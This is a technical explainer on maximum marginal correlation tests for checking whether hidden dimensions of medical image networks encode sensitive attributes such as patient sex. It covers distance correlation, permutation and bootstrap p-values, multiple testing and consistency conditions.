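# Maximum marginal correlation tests for sensitive attributes in neural network activations

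## What does it mean for activations to depend on a sensitive attribute?

A maximum marginal correlation test checks whether one variable is related to any of a long list of others. An analyst measures how strongly the variable is correlated with each of the others, takes the largest value, and calculates how often chance alone would produce a value that large. Shen and Dong (2020), in *High-Dimensional Independence Testing via Maximum and Average Distance Correlations*, developed a general-purpose test of this kind and used it to test whether any of 318 peptide levels in blood plasma was related to the type of cancer a person had. The same procedure can be applied to a neural network's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally. The variable is then a sensitive attribute, meaning something the network's task should not depend on, such as a patient's sex or the hospital that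 took the scan.

### Activations, hidden dimensions and attributes

A neural network that classifies images is a chain of layers. The units in each layer combine the numbers from the previous layer and output new ones. A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given image. The activations of a layer form a vector, and each coordinate of that vector is a hidden dimension.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, trained DenseNet-121, a widely used image network, to detect 14 conditions in chest X-rays. For each condition, a final prediction layer computes a weighted sum of the 1,024 activations in the last hidden layer, with weights learned in training, and converts it into a number between zero and one. The hidden dimensions are unlabelled, so nobody can tell by looking whether dimension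 317, for example, tracks fluid around the lungs, breast tissue or something a radiologist wouldn't recognise. One of the two public datasets they used, CheXpert, provided 127,118 scans from 42,884 patients, along with each patient's recorded sex. Each scan therefore has a row of 1,024 activations, paired with the patient's sex, female or male.

The activation vector is X = (X₁, …, Xₚ), with p = 1,024 here, A is the attribute, and n is the number of independent cases. In this example, n is the number of patients, not scans, because scans of the same patient share anatomy. CheXpert has about three scans per patient, so counting each scan as a separate case would overstate the evidence. To avoid this, Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, averaged each patient's vectors before relating them to sex, race or age.

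A sensitive attribute may be a protected trait or a spurious cue. Gupta et al. (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, looked for two protected traits, race and sex, and one cue, the view from which the X-ray was taken. Chest drains are another cue because they treat collapsed lungs, so a classifier can score well on that condition by detecting the tube. A network does not necessarily rely on an attribute that its activations contain, and *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) reports that in medical image models, the presence of an attribute in the activations does not predict whether the model relies on it.

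### Three hypotheses about independence

Two variables are independent if knowing the value of one doesn't change the distribution of the other. With 1,024 activations and one attribute, this definition leads to three hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Formal statement | In the X-ray example |
|---|---|---|
| Joint independence | A ⊥ (X₁, …, Xₚ) | Nobody could guess sex better than chance from all 1,024 activations together |
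| Marginal independence | A ⊥ Xⱼ for every j | Nobody could guess sex better than chance from any one activation alone |
| Conditional independence of dimension j | A ⊥ Xⱼ given all the other dimensions | Activation j adds nothing about sex to what the other 1,023 contain |

Joint independence implies marginal independence. If the whole vector has the same distribution in women and men, so does each coordinate, because the vector's distribution determines each coordinate's.

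The converse is false, because two activations can jointly depend on a sensitive attribute even when each is independent of it. For example, let A be 0 for men and 1 for women, with both equally common. Let X₁ be 0 or 1 by a fair coin toss, independent of sex, and let X₂ equal X₁ for men and the opposite of X₁ for women. X₂ is then 1 half the time in both groups, so neither X₁ nor X₂ alone helps to guess sex. Together they determine it, because they are equal for every man and different for every woman. Shen and Dong use this construction, known as exclusive-or (XOR), as a counterexample and remark that such cases require special construction. Whether trained networks come close to it is an empirical question.

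A test that checks each activation dimension separately against the attribute is a test of marginal independence. *A Powerful Bootstrap Test of Independence in High Dimensions* (Olivares, Olma and Wilhelm, 2026) explicitly targets marginal independence and lists checking machine learning predictions against protected characteristics among the test's uses. Evidence against marginal independence is also evidence against joint independence, but finding none leaves joint independence undecided, however many patients the analyst has.

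Conditional independence neither implies marginal independence nor follows from it. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) show this with two examples in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*. In the first, the outcome is the XOR of X₁ and X₂, so X₁ doesn't help predict the outcome alone but determines it once X₂ is known. In the second, X₁ determines the outcome and X₂ is X₁ plus random error, so X₂ varies with the outcome but adds no information once X₁ is known.

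Statisticians who want the smallest sufficient set of predictors test the conditional hypothesis. In an example about house prices from *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025), number of rooms and floor area overlap, so a measure of unique contribution should give both less importance. The paper also has to assume that no variable is an exact function of the others, because two perfect copies would each be redundant given the other and neither would count as important. In an audit of a layer with many near-duplicate dimensions, a conditional test could therefore fail to flag most of the dimensions that vary with sex, whereas a marginal test is meant to find all of them.

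### False positives, power and shuffled labels

In a finite sample, activations for women and men will differ slightly in every dimension by chance. A test's false positive rate is the probability of concluding that a dimension depends on sex when it does not. Its power is the probability of detecting a dependence that exists.

The p-value is the probability, if activations and sex are independent, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. A permutation test estimates it directly by shuffling the recorded sexes among the patients while keeping each patient's row of activations intact. Shuffling breaks any link between activations and sex but preserves the links among the 1,024 dimensions. The analyst recomputes the measure of dependence after each of, say, 1,000 shuffles. The estimated p-value is the share of shuffles in which the measure is at least as large as with the real labels.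 Declaring a dependence whenever the p-value is at most 0.05 sets the false positive rate at about 5 per cent.

A common measure of the size of a difference is d, the gap between the two group means in one dimension divided by the standard deviation within groups. At d = 0.2, with bell-shaped distributions, a random member of the group with the higher mean would have a larger activation than a random member of the other group only about 56 per cent of the time. With 200 women and 200 men, a standard two-sided test of means at the 5 per cent level would detect such a difference about half the time. A dimension can also depend on sex when d is zero, for instance when women's activations have the same mean as men's but a wider spread. Comparisons of means miss that kind of dependence, which is one reason to use broader measures.

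If no dimension depends on sex, testing each of 1,024 dimensions at the 5 per cent level still produces about 51 false alarms on average, and testing 10,000 produces 500. These averages hold even when the dimensions are correlated, but the false alarms then tend to cluster, with few in one sample and many in another. If the 1,024 tests are independent, at least one false alarm is almost certain. The probability of at least one false alarm is called the family-wise error rate when the aim is to identify particular dimensions.

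The crudest remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, so that a dimension counts only if its p-value is below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. This makes real differences much harder to detect. For the difference of d = 0.2 in 400 patients, power in that one dimension falls from about 52 per cent to about 2 per cent. The maximum test deals with the same problem by comparing the largest measured value with the largest values that arise under independence.

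With power that low, a non-significant result is very weak evidence of independence. To show that two quantities were unrelated in a related context, Askari and Golnari required the whole 95 per cent confidence interval of the correlation to lie within 0.1 of zero, rather than relying on large p-values. An auditor who wants to report that a layer is free of sex information needs similar evidence.

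### What a linear probe measures

Most studies of attributes in activations train a linear probe rather than test each dimension separately. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced these probes for examining the layers of a network. The researcher keeps the network fixed and fits weights w₁, …, wₚ so that the score w₁X₁ + … + wₚXₚ predicts the attribute, then measures how well the score predicts the attribute in patients left out of the fitting. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen woman scores above a randomly chosen man. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ordering gives 1.

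Sex is easy to detect in chest X-ray networks by this measure. Glocker and colleagues obtained AUCs above 0.90 for sex from their disease detector, a network trained only on male patients, and a network trained on everyday photographs. A high AUC therefore shows that the activations contain information about sex, but not that training on disease put it there. Askari and Golnari found AUCs of 0.89, 0.98 and 1.00 for sex on CheXpert with three more recent image models.

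A probe tests whether A can be predicted from the activations. A per-dimension test checks which coordinates vary with A, and the probe's weights are a poor substitute for it. Suppose X₂ is noise independent of sex, and X₁ is the same noise plus A. Then X₁ − X₂ equals A exactly, so a probe can separate women from men without error, but it has to give X₂ as much weight as X₁. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10, the sex difference in X₁ is only d = 0.1, which a per-dimension test could miss in a few hundred patients.

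Still, a linear score cannot create a difference in means out of nothing. The covariance between the score and A is the weighted sum of the covariances between each Xⱼ and A:

cov(w₁X₁ + … + wₚXₚ, A) = w₁cov(X₁, A) + … + wₚcov(Xₚ, A).

If every term on the right is zero, the average score is the same for women and men whatever the weights. So an attribute that shifts the average of some linear score must correlate with at least one hidden dimension, even if the correlation is too weak to detect in the sample. If the attribute is encoded nonlinearly, as in XOR, it can be uncorrelated with every dimension.

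*Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) applied both approaches to models that match X-rays with written reports. It compared the mean vectors of patient groups coordinate by coordinate and found small differences spread across the dimensions. A linear probe on one of the models, MedImageInsight, still reached an AUC of 0.98 for sex. On another, MedCLIP, the linear probe reached only 0.59, while a small neural network trained on the same vectors reached 0.94. Evidently, the linear probe could not use much of the information about sex in MedCLIP's vectors. Single coordinates could still reveal that information, since a coordinate can differ between women and men in spread or shape as well as in mean.

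### Two similar-sounding ideas

The fairness literature also uses the term "maximal correlation", for the Hirschfeld-Gebelein-Rényi coefficient, or HGR. *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) traces it to a paper by Hirschfeld in 1935 and later work by Gebelein and Rényi. As *Robust Non-Linear Correlations via Polynomial Regression* (2025) explains, HGR is the highest ordinary correlation obtainable by transforming the two variables:

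HGR(U, V) = sup ρ(f(U), g(V)),

where ρ is Pearson's correlation and the supremum runs over functions f and g. It is zero only when U and V are independent. A standard normal variable and its cosine, for example, have a Pearson correlation of zero but an HGR of 1.

HGR takes a maximum over an infinite space of functions, whereas the maximum test takes one over the p coordinates, max(D(X₁, A), …, D(Xₚ, A)), for a fixed measure of dependence D, and identifies the dimension with the largest value. Grari, El Hajouji and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Unbiased Representations via Rényi Minimization*, applied HGR to a whole hidden representation and a sensitive attribute, using two neural networks to approximate f and g. Sohn, Lin and Song (2026), in *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, prove that applying a function to the vector can never raise its HGR with A. Selecting one coordinate is such a function,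 so no single dimension can have a higher HGR with sex than the full vector has. The XOR example shows the largest possible gap, since each dimension has an HGR of 0 with sex and the pair has an HGR of 1.

Tests of mutual independence are the other source of confusion, partly because some of them also use maxima. Mutual independence means that the coordinates of X are independent of one another, so their joint distribution is the product of their p marginal distributions. That hypothesis does not involve the attribute. Shen and Dong warn that methods for one problem generally do not apply to the other, and Olivares and colleagues place no restriction on the dependence among the listed variables. A network computes all its hidden dimensions from the same image, so they will usually correlate, and a test of mutual independence would reject for almost any trained network, including one whose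 activations had no relation to sex. Conversely, 1,024 mutually independent dimensions could include one that recorded sex perfectly.

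## How does the maximum marginal correlation test work?

Statisticians had studied the largest of many correlations for years before this test appeared, including in regression. In 2015 McKeague and Qian asked whether any of p predictors is correlated with a response. They regressed the response on each predictor separately, picked the predictor with the steepest slope and tested that slope. If no predictor matters, there is no best one to find, and the selected slope doesn't follow the usual bell curve, so they used an adapted form of resampling to test it. Zhang and Laber later used the largest t-statistic (a slope divided by its standard error) and simulated its distribution when no predictor matters. Chen's *MarginalMaxTest* (2025) provides software for that version.

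Hill (2026), in *A High Dimensional Wild Bootstrap Max-Test*, points out that a test doesn't need to select a predictor. The selected slope is the largest of the p slopes in absolute value, so an analyst can study that maximum directly. All these tests detect only covariance between the response and a predictor, so they miss any dependence that leaves the covariance at zero.

Existing measures can detect any kind of dependence between two vectors, given enough data, but they lose power as irrelevant dimensions accumulate. *High-Dimensional Independence Testing and Maximum Marginal Correlation* (Shen, 2020) proposes computing such a measure for one coordinate at a time and keeping the largest value. The revised paper, written with Yuexiao Dong, studies both the maximum and the average and corrects some of the original theory.

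### The procedure

The analyst starts with n patients, each with a row of p activations and a value of the attribute, and then takes these steps:

1. For each hidden dimension j, compute a measure of dependence Dⱼ between that dimension and the attribute.
2. Record the largest value, M = max(D₁, …, Dₚ).
3. Shuffle the attribute labels among the patients, recompute all p measures with the shuffled labels, and record the new maximum.
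4. Repeat step 3 until there are R shuffled maxima, M₁, …, M_R.
5. Compute the p-value as (1 + the number of shuffled maxima that are at least M) / (R + 1).

Every dimension has to be compared with the same shuffled labels within a round. The maxima across rounds then show how large the largest of p chance correlations with the labels tends to be in these activations, given the correlations among the dimensions.

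For the last step, Shen and Dong instead divide the number of shuffled maxima that exceed M by R, which gives a p-value of zero if none does. Phipson and Smyth object to this common practice in *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016). A list of all possible shuffles would include the true labelling, so the p-value could never be zero, and looking at fewer shuffles can't justify a stronger claim.

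Dividing the count by the number of shuffles, instead of using the formula in step 5, raises the false positive rate. If activations and sex are independent, the true labelling is just one more random labelling, so with 100 shuffles and no ties, M is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking. Dividing the count by 100 and rejecting at 0.05 or below means rejecting when at most five shuffled maxima exceed M, which happens with probability 6/101, or 5.9 per cent. The formula in step 5 rejects when at most four do, with probability 5/101, or just under 5 per cent. At R = 1,000 the uncorrected rate is 5.1 per cent, so the error is small. A p-value of exactly zero is a bigger problem if the analyst then corrects for multiple tests, because it stays significant after any correction.

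*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the corrected formula is exact when every shuffle produces a different labelling and none reproduces the true one. Repeats are very unlikely here, since 200 women and 200 men allow about 10¹¹⁹ labellings.

Testing the maximum also requires fewer shuffles. Separate permutation tests on 1,024 dimensions, with the 0.05 threshold divided by 1,024, would need at least 20,479 shuffles before any dimension could be significant. The maximum test produces a single p-value, which can reach 0.05 with as few as 19 shuffles, although Shen says 100 or 1,000 is typical.

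### Unbiased distance correlation

The procedure works with any measure of dependence, and Shen's default is distance correlation. It tests whether patients who are far apart in one variable also tend to be far apart in the other. Let xᵢ be patient i's activation in the dimension of interest and aᵢ the attribute, coded 0 for men and 1 for women. The calculation starts with the distance between every two patients, sᵢⱼ = |xᵢ − xⱼ|, and centres it:

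Sᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ − (sum of row i)/(n − 2) − (sum of row j)/(n − 2) + (sum of all entries)/((n − 1)(n − 2)).

The same formula turns the attribute distances |aᵢ − aⱼ| into centred values Tᵢⱼ. The distance covariance is the sum of SᵢⱼTᵢⱼ over all i ≠ j, divided by n(n − 3). The distance variance of a variable is its distance covariance with itself. The distance correlation is the distance covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variables' distance variances.

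Suppose two men have activations 1 and 2, and two women have activations 4 and 5. The rows of the activation distance matrix sum to 8, 6, 6 and 8, for a total of 28. The centred distance between the two men is 1 − 8/2 − 6/2 + 28/6 = −4/3.

| Pair of activations | Distance | Centred | Sex distance | Centred | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (both men) | 1 | −4/3 | 0 | −2/3 | 8/9 |
| 1 and 4 | 3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
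| 1 and 5 | 4 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| 2 and 4 | 2 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| 2 and 5 | 3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| 4 and 5 (both women) | 1 | −4/3 | 0 | −2/3 | 8/9 |

The products add up to 8/3. Each pair counts twice, so we double this sum and divide by n(n − 3), which is 4, to get a distance covariance of 4/3. The same arithmetic gives distance variances of 8/3 for the activations and 2/3 for sex. The square root of their product is also 4/3, so the distance correlation is 1.

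There are six ways to label two of these four patients as women. Two of these labelings separate the low activations from the high ones and give a distance correlation of 1. The other four give −0.5. The estimator is unbiased in the sense that its average over all six labelings is zero. The permutation p-value is 2/6, so even perfect separation is weak evidence with four patients.

Székely and Rizzo introduced this form of centring in *Partial Distance Correlation with Methods for Dissimilarities* (2013). *On independence testing using the (partial) distance correlation* (2025) explains that the older estimator is biased upwards in small samples. In the example above, it averages about 0.43 over the six labellings on the same squared scale, even though random labels carry no information. A permutation test largely corrects for this bias, because the bias affects the shuffled values too, but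 the faster method described below needs the corrected version.

A negative value means that the sample shows less dependence than chance would produce on average. The measure behaves like a squared correlation, so a value as small as 0.009 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.1 when the groups differ in mean.

### Choosing a measure for a yes/no attribute

For a binary attribute such as recorded sex, Pearson's correlation measures only the difference between the two group means. For groups of equal size, it equals d/√(d² + 4), where d is the standardised difference in means. If a neuron's activations average zero in both groups but have a standard deviation of 1 in men and 2 in women, the correlation is zero, even though an activation of 4 would almost certainly come from a woman.

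Distance correlation detects this because two women tend to be further apart than two men. Kernel measures, such as the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, detect it too. They replace distance with a similarity score that falls as two values move apart. *The Chi-Square Test of Distance Correlation* (Shen, Panda and Vogelstein, 2019) treats the kernel criterion as distance correlation with a different way of measuring distance. The analyst has to choose how quickly the score falls, and that choice affects which differences stand out.

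Another approach is Sourav Chatterjee's rank correlation, published in 2021. For a yes/no attribute such as sex, it amounts to ordering the patients by activation and counting how often neighbours differ. With 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and activation independent of sex, about 1,000 neighbouring pairs differ, with a standard deviation of about 22. In the example with unequal spread, the expected number falls to about 840 because most patients at both ends of the ordering are women. A shift in means of d = 0.2 lowers it only to about 990, well within chance variation.

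The table shows the values each measure would take with unlimited data, assuming bell-shaped activations and equal-sized groups. The last column gives the approximate 5 per cent cut-off for the largest value across 4,096 independent dimensions with 2,000 patients.

| Measure | Means differ by d = 0.2 | Same mean, standard deviation doubled | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's correlation, squared | 0.010 | 0 | 0.0095 |
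| Distance correlation | 0.009 | 0.049 | 0.0090 |
| Chatterjee's rank correlation | 0.010 | 0.16 | 0.094 |

Pearson's correlation and distance correlation would each detect the small shift in means about half the time. Distance correlation loses very little power on that shift, and it also detects the change in spread. Chatterjee's measure would almost never detect the small shift. Distance correlation therefore looks like the better default for a first scan of a layer, with Pearson's correlation as a fast alternative when only mean differences matter.

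For the regression tests, Hill found in simulations that the largest raw slope usually works at least as well as the largest t-statistic, but raw slopes depend on units, and hidden dimensions can have very different scales. The slope from regressing sex on an activation is their covariance divided by the activation's variance, so noise from dimensions that barely vary could dominate the maximum. Correlation-type measures avoid this because rescaling an activation doesn't change them.

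A 0/1 attribute also makes some measures equivalent. In *Conditional Mean and Quantile Dependence Testing in High Dimension*, Zhang, Yao and Shao (2017) measure whether the response's average changes with each predictor, then sum this measure over all predictors. In general, this can miss dependence, because a predictor could change only the response's spread. But if the response is 0 for men and 1 for women, its average is the proportion of women, which must vary with any predictor the response depends on. In this case, their measure equals half the distance covariance.

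Shen and colleagues code an attribute with several categories, such as race, by giving each category its own 0/1 column and treating the columns together as one attribute. This makes any two different groups equally far apart. Numbering the groups 1, 2 and 3 would put the first and third twice as far apart as neighbouring ones, which has no meaning. *Semi-Distance Correlation and Its Applications* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a measure designed for the dependence between a categorical variable and a vector, which is zero only when the two are independent.

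### A p-value without shuffling

If the measure is unbiased distance correlation, a formula can replace the shuffles. Shen and Dong compute the p-value as

1 − P(χ²₁ < nM + 1)ᵖ,

where χ²₁ is a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom, meaning the square of a standard normal variable. For a single dimension, P(χ²₁ < nM + 1) approximates the probability that chance gives a distance correlation below M. Raising it to the power p gives the probability that all p dimensions stay below M, provided they are independent of one another. Hidden dimensions seldom are.

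In a layer with 4,096 hidden dimensions, a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a probability of 0.95^(1/4,096), or about 0.9999875, for each dimension. A χ²₁ variable stays below 19.1 with that probability. With n = 2,000 patients, the largest distance correlation, M, therefore has to reach (19.1 − 1)/2,000, or about 0.009. If M were 0.012, nM + 1 would be 25 and the p-value would be about 0.002.

The cut-off grows slowly with the size of the layer, from 3.8 for one dimension to 16.4 for 1,024 and 29.7 for a million. The distance correlation needed is a little over six times as large for 4,096 dimensions as for one.

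The approximation comes from Shen and colleagues, who show that under independence, n times the distance correlation approaches a weighted sum of terms Z² − 1, where each Z is a standard normal variable and the squared weights add up to 1. The weights depend on how the two variables are distributed, so the exact distribution of the sum differs from one hidden dimension to another, but its mean is always 0 and its variance always 2. χ²₁ − 1 has the same mean and variance but puts all the weight on one term. This makes extreme values more likely, so χ²₁ − 1 overstates the probability of a large correlation arising by chance, which makes the test conservative.

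When both variables are yes/no, the limit is exactly χ²₁ − 1. For an activation spread evenly over a range and a yes/no attribute, the weights are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. With 4,096 independent dimensions of this kind, the actual error rate is roughly 3.5 per cent rather than the nominal 5 per cent, so the test is modestly conservative. The older t-test for distance correlation rejects too often. In one set of simulations by Shen and colleagues, it rejected about 7 per cent of the time when the variables were independent, against about 5 per cent for the permutation test.

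There is less evidence for the approximation this far into the tail. The theorem applies to sufficiently large samples and sufficiently small error levels, and Shen and colleagues suggest that 20 observations and a level of 0.05 are enough in practice. With 4,096 dimensions, the formula needs to be accurate for events that happen once in 80,000 samples. Shen and colleagues compared the simulated and approximate distributions using 10,000 samples, too few to reveal much about events that rare. An analyst who gets a borderline result from the formula should confirm it by shuffling.

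The formula's main advantage is speed. Computing one distance correlation takes time proportional to n log n, and Shen and colleagues tested a million pairs of observations within ten seconds on an ordinary computer. At that rate, scanning 4,096 dimensions with 2,000 patients would take about 45 seconds, and adding 1,000 shuffles would take about twelve and a half hours. Careful programming can cut this considerably, because shuffling the labels does not change the distances between activations or either distance variance. The analyst can therefore sort each dimension once and reuse the result. With Pearson's correlation, a single matrix multiplication computes all the shuffles in seconds.

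### What the consistency theorems cover

A test is consistent against a kind of dependence if its power approaches 1 as the sample grows. The 2020 paper described the maximum test as consistent against every dependence between two vectors. Its proof treated independence of every pair of coordinates as equivalent to independence of the whole vectors, but the XOR example shows that the two are not equivalent. The revised paper claims only that the test is consistent when at least one hidden dimension, taken alone, depends on the attribute.

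If dimension j depends on the attribute, its sample distance correlation converges to some positive number c, and the maximum cannot converge to anything lower, regardless of the number of other dimensions. When no dimension depends on the attribute, the maximum must converge to zero, because otherwise the largest chance correlation among the irrelevant dimensions could match c. The maximum must also converge to zero when the labels are shuffled, since the test compares the observed maximum with those from shuffled labels.

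The second part determines how fast the layer may grow relative to the sample. The 2020 paper used a crude bound on the probability of large coincidences and required p to grow more slowly than n². Shen and Dong instead use the chi-square tail, which gives a probability of roughly e^(−nε/2)/√n that one irrelevant dimension exceeds a small number ε. For all p dimensions to stay below ε, p times this probability must go to zero.

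The revised paper concludes that p may grow at any rate slower than √n·eⁿ. This limit is too high, because the last step of the proof drops ε from the exponent. The maximum has to fall below every positive ε, which requires log p to grow more slowly than n. If p grew like e^(0.01n), it would satisfy the printed condition, but the bound would fail for any ε below 0.02.

Coin tosses provide a counterexample. Suppose the attribute is a fair coin toss for each patient, and the layer consists of n·2ⁿ columns of other independent fair coin tosses. The printed condition holds because n·2ⁿ grows more slowly than √n·eⁿ. But each column matches the attribute for all n patients with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the expected number of perfect copies is n, and the probability of none is at most e^(−n). The largest distance correlation is therefore almost certainly 1, even though every column is independent of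 the attribute. With 20 patients, this requires about 21 million columns, while √n·eⁿ is about 2 billion.

Another gap in the proof is that it applies the chi-square tail at nε, which grows with n, whereas the underlying theorem concerns a fixed error level. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far averages of bounded quantities stray from their expected values, closes this gap if activations are bounded and no dimension's variance shrinks towards zero. It also requires log p to grow more slowly than n. Hill reaches a similar but stricter condition for the regression version, where log p must grow more slowly than some power of n that depends on how strongly successive observations are related and how heavy the tails of the data are.

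None of this restricts ordinary audits much, because the natural logarithm of 4,096 is 8.3, which is tiny next to 2,000 patients. The assumption that c stays fixed matters more. The 2020 paper's theorem excludes cases such as a response equal to the sum of p independent coordinates, where each coordinate matters less as p grows. With 4,096 coordinates of equal variance, each has a correlation of only 1/64 with the sum, and it would take about 78,000 patients for a typical coordinate to reach the cut-off for Pearson's correlation.

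## When can the p-value be trusted, and which dimensions may be named?

A p-value for the largest of thousands of association measures must account for the correlations among the hidden dimensions. The right method also depends on the claim. An auditor who claims that dimension 317 contains information about sex needs stronger protection against error than one who claims only that the layer does.

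### Correlated dimensions

Shuffling the labels accounts for correlation between activation dimensions without modelling it. Romano and Wolf (2003) state in *Exact and Approximate Stepdown Methods For Multiple Hypothesis Testing* that any test of this type needs the transformed data to have the same distribution as the original data when the null hypothesis is true. Here the transformation is a shuffle of the recorded sexes, and the null hypothesis is joint independence, meaning that a patient's whole row of activations is independent of sex. If that holds, shuffling the labels does not change the distribution of the data. Because each row stays intact, the test is valid for any pattern of correlation, even in small samples.

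The chi-square formula, by contrast, treats the dimensions as independent. Suppose a layer of 4,096 dimensions contains only 512 distinct ones, each repeated eight times. The largest of the 4,096 measures is then the largest of 512, so the 5 per cent cut-off for nM + 1 should be about 15.1, but the formula uses 19.1. With 2,000 patients, the largest distance correlation has to reach 0.009 instead of 0.007, and the false positive rate falls from 5 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. Shen points out this loss of power when dimensions repeat, but the simulations in the 2020 paper use only independent dimensions and so don't measure it.

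In large samples, correlation between the dimensions cannot make the formula's p-value too small, so it is no reason to doubt a significant result. Under joint independence, the p measures behave like sums of squares of correlated normal variables. The Gaussian correlation inequality, which Thomas Royen proved in 2014, implies that correlation can only raise the probability that all of them stay below a common cut-off. A result that narrowly misses significance is worth checking with shuffles, because correlation can make the formula's p-value too large.

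*On the properties of distance covariance for categorical data* (2024) finds that even for a single pair of variables, the chi-square approximation is slightly conservative when the table is large and sparse, such as a table of binned activations against many hospitals. The paper offers a weighted version that is quick to compute for categorical data.

### When each dimension is independent but the layer is not

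A permutation test of the maximum can reject because the layer as a whole depends on sex, even if no single dimension does. As an extreme case, suppose 90 per cent of the patients are men. All 1,024 activations are perfectly correlated among the men and unrelated to one another among the women, but each activation alone has the same bell-shaped distribution in both sexes.

The analyst compares the mean of each activation in women and men. Most of the chance variation comes from the smaller group, the women, so the 1,024 differences have a pairwise correlation of only 0.1. After a shuffle, both groups are about 90 per cent male, and the correlation becomes 0.9. Highly correlated values have a smaller maximum, so the shuffled cut-off is only about 2.9 standard errors. The real maximum exceeds this cut-off about 95 per cent of the time. Rejecting joint independence is correct here, but naming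 the dimension with the largest difference is a mistake.

If the groups are the same size, the real and shuffled correlations agree in large samples and the problem disappears for comparisons of means. An auditor can therefore reduce the risk by drawing equal numbers of women and men.

Olivares and colleagues demonstrate a related problem with whole-vector tests. They simulated 50 normal variables whose correlation with one another rose with an attribute X, while each variable alone stayed independent of X. Two tests that compute a single distance covariance or distance correlation from the whole vector rejected more often as the effect grew stronger. The joint dependence was real, so the rejections are errors only if the analyst reads them as evidence about individual variables. A sum test based on per-variable distance covariances controlled its error rate, as did several rank-based sum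 tests. They conjecture, but don't prove, that these sum tests are valid for per-variable independence.

### A bootstrap that does not shuffle

Olivares and colleagues designed their own test so that it needs only per-variable independence. It takes the largest of p Chatterjee rank correlations. For an attribute such as age, the procedure is as follows:

1. Sort the patients by age. In each hidden dimension, replace every activation with its rank divided by n, written Uᵢ for the i-th patient in the order.
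2. Compute ξ = 1 − 3n/(n² − 1) × (the sum of |Uᵢ₊₁ − Uᵢ| over neighbouring patients). If activation is independent of age, neighbours differ by a third on average and ξ is close to zero. If activation follows age closely, neighbours have similar ranks and ξ approaches 1.
3. Compute Wᵢ = 2 − 3|Uᵢ₊₁ − Uᵢ| − 6Uᵢ(1 − Uᵢ) for each pair of neighbours. These terms average zero under independence, and their sum reproduces the chance variation in ξ.
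4. Group the terms into blocks of q, leaving out one term between blocks, and add up each block. Neighbouring terms share a patient, but blocks separated in this way do not.
5. Draw one random number from a standard normal distribution for each block, multiply the block's sum by it, and add up the results. Use the same random numbers in every dimension, and record the largest total across the dimensions, scaled by the square root of the number of terms used.
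6. Repeat step 5 several hundred times. The 95th percentile of the recorded maxima is the cut-off for √n times the largest ξ.

For block size, the paper recommends a whole number next to (n/16)^(1/3), which is 5 for 2,000 patients.

Because every dimension gets the same random numbers, the simulated totals have the same correlations as the real measures. *Covariance-based sample selection for heterogeneous data* (2018) gives this as the reason a similar bootstrap needs no Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. The bootstrap also keeps each patient's activations paired with that patient's age, so if two dimensions are correlated only among older patients, it preserves that pattern. A shuffle would spread the correlation over all ages.

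The paper proves that the false positive rate approaches 5 per cent as the sample grows, however the dimensions depend on one another, and even when there are far more dimensions than patients. Unlike the permutation test, the bootstrap is only approximate in a finite sample, so the paper also checks it on 5,000 simulated data sets of 500 observations each. The basic version was conservative when there were many variables. Dividing each measure by its standard deviation brought the error rate close to 5 per cent, though one of the two ways of doing this rejected slightly too often.

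Correlation of 0.5 among the variables hardly changed the bootstrap test's power, but it substantially reduced the power of whole-vector tests when only one variable depended on the attribute. The bootstrap test also did best when the relationship was a rapidly oscillating cosine, but whole-vector tests were more powerful when every variable had a linear relationship with the attribute. With 500 observations and 500 variables, the bootstrap took less than a second, whereas estimating the variance for the rank-based sum tests took more than 40 minutes.

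The bootstrap suits continuous attributes such as age much better than yes/no attributes such as sex. The theorem assumes continuous variables, so the paper suggests adding a little random noise to discrete ones. With recorded sex, this puts all the men before all the women, in random order within each sex. For 4,096 independent dimensions and 2,000 patients, a difference in means would have to be about d = 0.7 for the test to detect it half the time, compared with about 0.2 for distance correlation.

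Hill's wild bootstrap works better for small differences in means. It subtracts the average from the attribute, multiplies each patient's deviation by a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, and adds the average back. It then recomputes the slope for every dimension and records the largest. This leaves the activations unchanged and preserves the size of each patient's deviation on average, so the bootstrap gives the correct correlation of 0.1 in the lockstep example.

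Hill simulated samples of 100 to 400 observations with up to 715 predictors and correlations of up to 0.8 between predictors. The maximum test controlled its error rate well. A version that summed all the slopes rejected too often when the correlation was 0.8 and the sample was 100, and far too rarely when there were many independent predictors.

### From a rejection to a list of dimensions

After a rejection, the simplest approach is to name every dimension whose measure exceeds the cut-off for the maximum. A step-down procedure can often add more dimensions to this list. The analyst sets aside the dimensions already named, recomputes the cut-off for the largest of the remaining measures, names any dimension that now exceeds it, and repeats these steps until a round adds no dimensions. The cut-off falls because the largest chance value tends to be smaller when fewer dimensions remain. Peter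 Westfall and Stanley Young developed the version that uses shuffled labels. The analyst can reuse the same shuffles in every round, leaving out the dimensions already named.

Romano and Wolf explain why errors don't accumulate over repeated tests. When the procedure first names a dimension that is independent of sex, all the independent dimensions were still being tested at the start of that round. If removing dimensions never raises the cut-off, the cut-off in that round was at least as high as the one for the independent dimensions alone. The mistake can therefore happen only if the largest measure among the independent dimensions exceeds their own 5 per cent cut-off, which happens at most 5 per cent of the time.

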